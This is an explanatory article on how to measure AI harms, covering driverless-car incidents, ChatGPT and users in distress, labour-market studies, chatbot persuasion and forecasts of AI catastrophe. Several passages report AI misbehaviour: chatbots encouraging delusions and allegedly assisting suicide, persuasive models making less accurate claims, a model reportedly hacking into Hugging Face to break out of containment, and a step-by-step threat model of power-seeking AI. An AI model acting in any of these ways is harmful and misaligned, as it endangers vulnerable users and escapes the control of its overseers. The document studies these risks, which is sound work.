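On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led to a restriction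 in May, and the regulator said the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's fixes.

The ban is consistent with an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways. A car that speeds through a construction site without hitting anyone also doesn't add to the injury count, even though it could have killed a road worker. The regulator acted on that danger, which is called a hazard in the terms used for incident databases.

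Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for this fault, since a thousand miles of open freeway don't test whether a car can recognise a closed lane. A better rate would be the number of closures that Waymo's cars drove into divided by the number they came across. Waymo's public data include neither number.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That October it also estimated how many such people there were. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that, in a given week, around 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis, in which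 people lose touch with reality, or of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and little need for sleep. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania

Some people may be in both groups, so the two numbers can't simply be added. Multiplying them by 52 doesn't give a yearly total either, because someone who is suicidal for three months would be counted about thirteen times. Applying the 2025 percentages to a newer user count is also risky, since both ChatGPT and its users have changed.

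Small detection errors can greatly distort the measured rate of something this rare. Suppose only 0.05 percent of users really discuss suicidal plans, and OpenAI's method finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. OpenAI would then report 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

We need a base rate to judge whether 0.15 percent is high. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. The share of adults planning suicide in any given week would be about 0.03 percent if each of them had planned for one week, and 1.4 percent if each had planned all year. OpenAI's figure lies between the two and would match the survey if planning lasted five or six weeks on average. So the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than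 other people, even before allowing for differences in age and country or for people who never tell a chatbot about their plans.

The figure for psychosis and mania is also hard to interpret. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.07 percent. Many people with schizophrenia will go a week without showing signs of it in a chat, and some don't use chatbots at all, so the lower figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT protects people from psychosis.

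The main problem, which even a perfect base rate wouldn't fix, is that these figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she plans to kill herself may have made the plan before she opened the app. Suppose ChatGPT makes 1 percent of the 1.2 million worse and persuades 3 percent to get help they would not otherwise have sought. It then harms 12,000 people a week and helps 36,000. If the percentages were reversed, it would harm 36,000 and help 12,000, but OpenAI's estimate would still be 0.15 percent. The 1.2 million isn't an upper limit on harm either, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice to people who never mention suicide.

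OpenAI also tested how often ChatGPT's replies followed the company's rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share rose from 77 to 91 percent for prompts about suicide and from 27 to 92 percent for prompts about psychosis. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent for suicide prompts by 1.2 million would show that 108,000 suicidal people a week get a bad answer only if the test prompts were typical of real conversations. A reply may also break OpenAI's rules without doing damage, or follow them without helping.

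### Evidence that chatbots hurt people

Doctors' case reports can show how a chatbot might contribute to an illness. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief. She had also been losing sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so she might have become ill even without the chatbot. Doctors write up striking cases, so the number of case reports doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

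Clinical records cover many more patients. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. It found 38 patients whose use of a chatbot might have harmed them, often by making delusions worse. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07 percent, the same as OpenAI's figure, but this isn't a harm rate, because many of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot and the search could find only what patients had mentioned and staff had written down. The study is good evidence that clinicians see such cases in ordinary practice and that nobody yet counts them systematically.

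A randomised trial can show cause and effect, but only for the factors the researchers randomise. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice versions, and to a type of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

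The trial was also far too small to detect rare harms. If OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent applied to the trial's 981 participants, on average fewer than one would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

Lawsuits have drawn much more attention than any of these studies. In one, a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more state attorneys general followed in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

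The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers, politics and grieving families' willingness to go to court, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. A complaint also gives only one side's account. But a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents that no researcher could get, and these might show what OpenAI knew about the risks and when. That evidence would be very important in deciding whether the company was negligent, even if it revealed little about how many users come to harm.

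### Who holds the missing data

| What an outsider needs | Driverless cars | Chatbots and mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | NHTSA collects and publishes companies' crash reports | Hospitals, clinics and coroners hold records, which often don't mention chatbots |
| Exposure | Waymo publishes its miles; other companies keep theirs | Companies hold users, hours and messages, by age and country |
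| Comparison group | States publish police-reported crashes and total mileage | Health services and survey agencies would have to record who uses chatbots |
| What happened beforehand | Companies hold the cars' sensor recordings | Companies and users hold the chats; clinics hold medical histories |
| Version of the system | Companies | Companies |

For cars, the biggest gap is missing mileage data, and it would be easy to close. American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes as a longstanding complaint of researchers and some members of Congress. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the gap by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports. But a mix can mislead, because if a company eliminates most of its crashes at intersections, rear-end crashes become a larger share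 of the total even if there are no more of them than before. Similarly, TechSpot notes that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, but this might only mean that Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night.

Even with more mileage data, crash reports would need to be easier to compare with police records. Teoh and colleagues warn that researchers can't keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow. For failures that don't end in a crash, California's regulator has proposed quarterly reports of system failures from companies already carrying the public, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

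Rates are harder to calculate for chatbots because no single organisation has both the chats and the medical records. OpenAI can see what a user wrote but usually can't tell whether he went to hospital the next day, and the hospital doesn't know what the chatbot told him. Researchers could ask a large group of people for permission to link their chats to their medical records, and follow them alongside similar people who rarely use chatbots, though people in crisis might be the least likely to agree. OpenAI could also give a safety update to a random half of its users a month before the rest, and researchers could compare hospital admissions among those in each half who had agreed to share their records. That would measure the effect of the update, but not of ChatGPT as a whole.

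## How to tell what AI caused

OpenAI could test a safety update on a random half of its users, but nobody can withhold AI from half of the American labour market or rerun an election without it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI from an imperfect comparison, such as an earlier trend or a group of workers whom AI affects less. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for estimates of job losses and false information, two harms that worry both experts and the public.

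### A million and a half missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers counted about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million there would have been if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

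The counterfactual here is a trend line extended about seven years beyond the data used to fit it. The shortfall is 4.5 percent, so if the line rose about two-thirds of a percentage point less each year, there would be no missing jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so someone who assumes it would otherwise have stayed level will find 700,000 missing jobs instead of 1.5 million.

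Neither number estimates AI's effect. The report's subtitle begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. AI, higher rates and the end of the boom would all push employment below the old trend, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how much each contributed.

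Asking employers wouldn't solve the problem. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI for a hiring freeze sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

### Difference-in-differences

Comparing two groups can show AI's effect more clearly than a trend in one group. Researchers using *difference-in-differences* measure how much an outcome changed in a group that AI affects strongly, then subtract the change in a group that it affects less. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

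Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison with records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. With 1,000 young workers in each group at the start, that would be:

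| Young workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −110 |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |

The difference between the two changes is −110 − 100 = −210, or 21 percentage points. In the counterfactual, employment in the more exposed occupations also grows to 1,100. The actual 890 is 19 percent lower, which is the study's headline figure. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. As in the Burning Glass report, the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than people losing their jobs.

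The method depends on an assumption called *parallel trends*, that the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. It also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group, which may be false here. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both groups would have had 995 workers in June 2026 without AI, but AI keeps 105 young people out of the more exposed occupations and all of them find work in the less exposed ones. Total employment would be the same with or without AI, but the method would estimate 210 missing jobs. That is twice the number missing from the more exposed occupations, because the method counts each person once as a loss to one group and again as a gain to the other.

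Reality is probably less extreme than this example. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by about 2 percent, while every older age group grew, so other jobs don't seem to have absorbed everyone. But the example shows why multiplying the 19 percent by the number of young office workers doesn't measure unemployment.

In a second comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such gap among experienced workers. If exposed occupations had declined for some reason unrelated to AI, one might expect their older employees to suffer too. A sceptic can answer that any hiring freeze hurts people looking for a first job far more than people who already have one. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, just when a freeze would keep them out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require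 a degree, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

### Which baseline?

Before ChatGPT, employment of young people in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations did not follow parallel trends. Employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, because of a boom early in the pandemic. The estimated relative decline therefore depends on the starting date. It is about 30 points from the mid-2020 peak, 18 from November 2022 and 17 from 2018–19. Only the 30-point estimate includes the end of the pandemic boom as part of the damage.

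Another possible counterfactual is that the decline between mid-2020 and November 2022 would have continued at the same pace. The most exposed occupations were losing roughly 5 points a year during that period. At that rate, they would have lost about 18 more points over the next three and a half years. That equals the entire decline since ChatGPT came out, so under this assumption AI caused none of it.

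Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the early fall was only the end of a boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, when the exposed occupations returned to their old position. Instead it went on for more than three years. Something other than the end of the boom must have kept it going, though not necessarily AI.

One other possible cause is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brookings cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations also began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differed in AI exposure but were alike in some other respect. The table gives their estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The intervals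 are calculated from their standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Change in employment since November 2022 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

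Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the estimate, but the measure of sensitivity to rates is imperfect. It is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies or banks. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is better evidence that interest rates don't explain it.

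Over-hiring after the pandemic was most notorious in the technology industry. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the over-hiring explanation.

Education is harder to deal with, because holding it constant halves the estimate, from about 18 points to 9. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, so that employers hired fewer of them in every graduate occupation, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people acquire at college, holding education constant also removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no more than 35 percent of workers hold degrees in any of the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson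 and colleagues reasonably treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

### Which jobs are exposed?

Measures of exposure differ because some researchers judge what AI could do and others record what people use it for. According to Brookings, some clerical occupations rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of actual use. A secretary might therefore be in the affected group in one study and the comparison group in another.

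For the youngest workers, the choice of measure makes only a small difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and each time employment fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They also used Anthropic's records of the tasks people bring to its model Claude, which show whether people hand over a whole task or get help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed over tasks, but not where they mostly got help. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. AI would produce this pattern, and there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would.

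Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used the same Anthropic records in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wages grew more slowly where AI use was high, but found no detectable effect on employment. These results seem to be the opposite of those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found an effect on employment and little on base pay.

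The employment results are easier to reconcile than the pay results. Edlich and Slok estimated effects for whole occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't see widespread job losses at that level either. In their sample, employment across all ages grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall. The pay results do conflict, perhaps partly because base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and tips.

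### Why other researchers see stability

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for disruption in the *occupational mix*, the shares of workers in different occupations. Its researchers argued that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reported that the labour market was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Brookings review also found that the mix had not started changing faster after ChatGPT's release, and that it was changing about as fast as it did in the years after commercial computers and the commercial internet arrived.

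The counterfactual in these comparisons is the speed of earlier change, so they can rule out a sudden upheaval in the whole workforce. They are much less suited to finding harm to a small group. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10 percent of workers, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A loss of 21 points among them comes to

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

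or at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. The occupational mix also ignores age. If companies replaced every 24-year-old programmer with a 40-year-old one, it would not change at all.

Unemployment figures have a similar gap, because a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Brookings cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations, but that comparison would leave out such graduates.

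In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) avoided this by looking at the graduates themselves. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to study unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree from June to August 2026. Young graduates' unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, so they compared 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared young graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Young graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in either comparison.

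Some discouraged graduates stop looking for work, so the official unemployment rate doesn't count them. Fairlie and Wu also counted everyone without a job who said they wanted one. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. The result is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. But it suggests that AI had not yet put large numbers of graduates out of work altogether.

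The best reason not to apply the 19 percent to the whole country comes from the payroll study itself, which repeated its comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 points there and 13.2 points in the ADP sample, which includes too many large firms and exposed occupations. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Most of the disagreement was in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau had also changed how it weights the survey, and without weights the survey's national gap would be 4.7 points.

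### Failing to find an effect

With all three controls, the payroll study's estimate is −8.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −19.2 to +3.2. The estimate is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI has no effect, because the interval is also compatible with the full 17.9-point decline in the table's first row.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. Suppose AI reduced young people's employment in the most exposed occupations by 8 points. The standard error of the estimate is 5.7 points, so an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 5.7 = 11.2 points to count as significant. Because of sampling noise, a study this precise would produce an estimate that large 29 percent of the time, which means its power is 29 percent. About seven in ten such studies would report no significant effect even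 though the effect was real.

The estimate from the American Community Survey isn't statistically significant either, but it is far more precise, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1 points. If the survey's weights are right, the national gap between 2022 and 2024 was small or absent, and the interval rules out a gap of 13 points.

A study can fail to detect an effect without showing that the effect is small. To show that it is small, the study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude large effects. Newspaper reports usually leave out the interval and say only that researchers "found no effect", which could describe either result.

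### Nine minutes with a chatbot

To measure political persuasion by AI, researchers can create a comparison group themselves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants in the treatment group rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so its ratings show what people would have thought without one.

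The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot built to persuade, combining the most effective models and techniques, could move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the same share remained for the average conversation, its effect after a month would be between 3.4 and 3.9 points.

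But a campaign without a chatbot would still send leaflets or volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A conversation with the same model was 2.9 points more persuasive than the message, so most of the conversation's effect would have occurred with the message alone. Compared with a good leaflet, the chatbot adds about 3 points rather than 9.

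Another possible counterfactual is that a human would have done the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. A campaign that replaced its best volunteers with chatbots would therefore be more persuasive in each conversation, and it could also hold many more of them.

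Persuasion can happen without misinformation, and a person who changes her mind because of good evidence hasn't been harmed. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, increased persuasion by less than half a point. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups produced less accurate claims. When researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods may have been a side effect of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

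### Why an election result wouldn't show it

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They thought AI would make false content more plentiful, convincing and personal, but that none of this would matter much. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that AI's effects had been far smaller than predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more.

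They argue mainly that false content has no effect until somebody pays attention to it, and that the internet was already full of falsehoods hardly anyone saw. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually look for it because it suits what they already believe, so a crude fake serves them about as well as a perfect one. Most other people get their political news from a few sources they trust.

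Simon and Altay also point to field experiments on political campaigns, in which the counterfactual is a randomly chosen group of voters whom the campaign leaves alone. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 such experiments in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They then ran nine more, and the average effect was again zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months. The effects on turnout were tiny, but the sample was large enough to distinguish them from zero.

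These experiments support the argument much better than the 2024 elections do. Nobody knows how those elections would have gone without AI, and AI could have slightly shifted a result that looks normal. An example with invented numbers shows how a chatbot can persuade people in a laboratory without having a noticeable effect on an election.

Suppose a state has 5 million voters, and 2 percent of them, or 100,000, have a long conversation with a chatbot that promotes one candidate. Immediately afterwards, 5 percent of these 100,000 people, or 5,000, would switch their vote to her. If 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day a month later, she gains 2,000 votes, which raises her share of the vote by 0.04 percentage points. If her opponent's chatbot wins half as many votes, her net gain falls to 1,000.

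No analyst could detect an effect of 0.04 points in an election result, but it could still decide who wins. It is far below a typical poll's margin of error, and the economy or a scandal can move votes by far more than a chatbot did here. But if 2,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 4,000 votes, which is enough to reverse a very close result.

The example also shows which assumptions critics of Simon and Altay have to dispute. One is the 2 percent figure for exposure, which is a guess. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 international survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news or information. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that by June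 2026 hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Political campaigns had reportedly begun to use AI for text conversations with voters.

Most of the field experiments tested advertising and visits by campaigners, so they can't rule out a larger effect from conversations that voters themselves start with chatbots. Two campaigns can buy opposing advertisements, but a popular chatbot with a slight political slant would push all its users in the same direction, so competing messages might do less to cancel its effect. Simon and Altay accept that people may come to trust AI more as it becomes more accurate, and that false content could matter more where voters have few other sources.

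The clearest evidence from 2026 shows that AI can persuade people, which is now hard to doubt, but it doesn't cover how people voted. Incident reports, such as the AI Incident Database's entries on Kosovo's election, show that people made and spread fake videos. These reports have no control group, so they can't show whether a video changed anyone's vote.

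## How to weigh possible catastrophes and add up different harms

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't study the risk by comparing groups, as economists do with workers in different occupations and campaign researchers do by not contacting a random group of voters. The probability could still be above zero, because companies haven't yet built the systems people fear most. Any estimate has to come from expert judgement, forecasters with a good record, arguments about how a disaster would unfold, or tests of what AI models can do.

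### Breaking a disaster into steps

A researcher who answers "5 percent" in a survey may not know where the number came from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made his reasoning easier to check by dividing one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power against their makers' wishes, into steps. Rose Hadshar, in a post she co-wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives his estimates for the period to 2070:

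- 65 percent that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically
- 80 percent that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them
- 40 percent that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways
- 65 percent that some deployed systems then do so with enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion

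Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all four is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135

or about 14 percent. Someone who disagrees can now point to the step they doubt. But the result is sensitive, since lowering every estimate by ten points gives 6 percent and raising every one by ten gives 25. The list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster, which would make 14 percent too low. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies similar step-by-step reasoning to several kinds of catastrophe.

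Tests can replace some guesses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody has to estimate whether a model can break out of containment. The breach doesn't show how often models will do this in ordinary use, or whether the damage could reach millions of people. A model's failure to do something dangerous in a test is even weaker evidence, because the next model may succeed.

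### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later tried to persuade the other group. Most spent dozens of hours on the project, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The paper treats the results as the best available forecasts of biological catastrophe, but not necessarily as correct.

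Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict one another's forecasts and earn more for doing so accurately. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

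The table gives the median forecasts from Hadshar. A catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
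| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the difference. When participants in a survey after the tournament had to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate rose to 1 percent and the experts' to 6 percent, still a sixfold gap.

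Debate hardly narrowed the gap either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because nobody would be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

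There are also more ordinary explanations. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, so these experts may have been unusually worried from the start. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast.

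In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time with video calls as part of the discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so a gap this wide isn't typical of experts and forecasters in general. But it does show that informed people can still disagree widely after weeks of reading the same material.

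### Who was right about the first few years?

By 2025, researchers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

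The experts are not necessarily the better guide to extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts were more wrong than the superforecasters about green technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so short-term accuracy isn't evidence for either side of the argument about extinction. The typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Such a formula is no help with extinction, since it would always predict that an unprecedented event won't happen.

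More recent forecasts of AI progress may also have been too cautious. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are a short list of famous mathematical questions, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. The early result fits the pattern from 2022, though it doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast. In spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

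In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. So superforecasters aren't always less worried about AI than the public is.

The experts' forecasts of a global catastrophe, defined by the same 10 percent death toll as in the tournament, depended on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert put the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures for those years are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Quoting the 10 percent risk without that condition therefore leaves out part of the forecast.

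### Multiplying probability by harm

To compare a possible catastrophe with harm that has already happened, analysts often calculate the *expected harm*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths gives

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

Nobody expects exactly 10,000 people to die. Either a million die or none do, and 10,000 is the average over many such gambles.

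Even a very small chance of catastrophe can mean a large number of expected deaths. A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so the superforecasters' 0.01 percent chance of one by 2030 comes to 80,000 expected deaths, and the experts' 0.35 percent comes to 2.8 million. A difference of about a third of a percentage point therefore changes the estimate by 2.7 million expected deaths. Even if each of the AI Incident Database's 1,618 incidents had killed ten people, the total would be 16,180, or about a fifth of the superforecasters' figure.

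Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study of risk specialists, note that the international standard for risk management recommends ranking risks in roughly this way. To see why, suppose a government faces a hundred unrelated dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people. On average, one of them will happen. If the government treats each 1 percent chance as zero, it will prepare for none of them, and if it waits for data before preparing, it will have no data until one of them has killed a million people.

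The main weakness of an expected-death calculation is the probability. The public's median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was either 5 percent or 1 in 15 million, depending on the answer format. With 8 billion people alive, 5 percent gives 400 million expected deaths and 1 in 15 million gives about 530. No decision should depend on a result that can change that much with the format of the question. Experts' answers are probably steadier, but the tournament gives no reason to think they are accurate to within a factor of ten.

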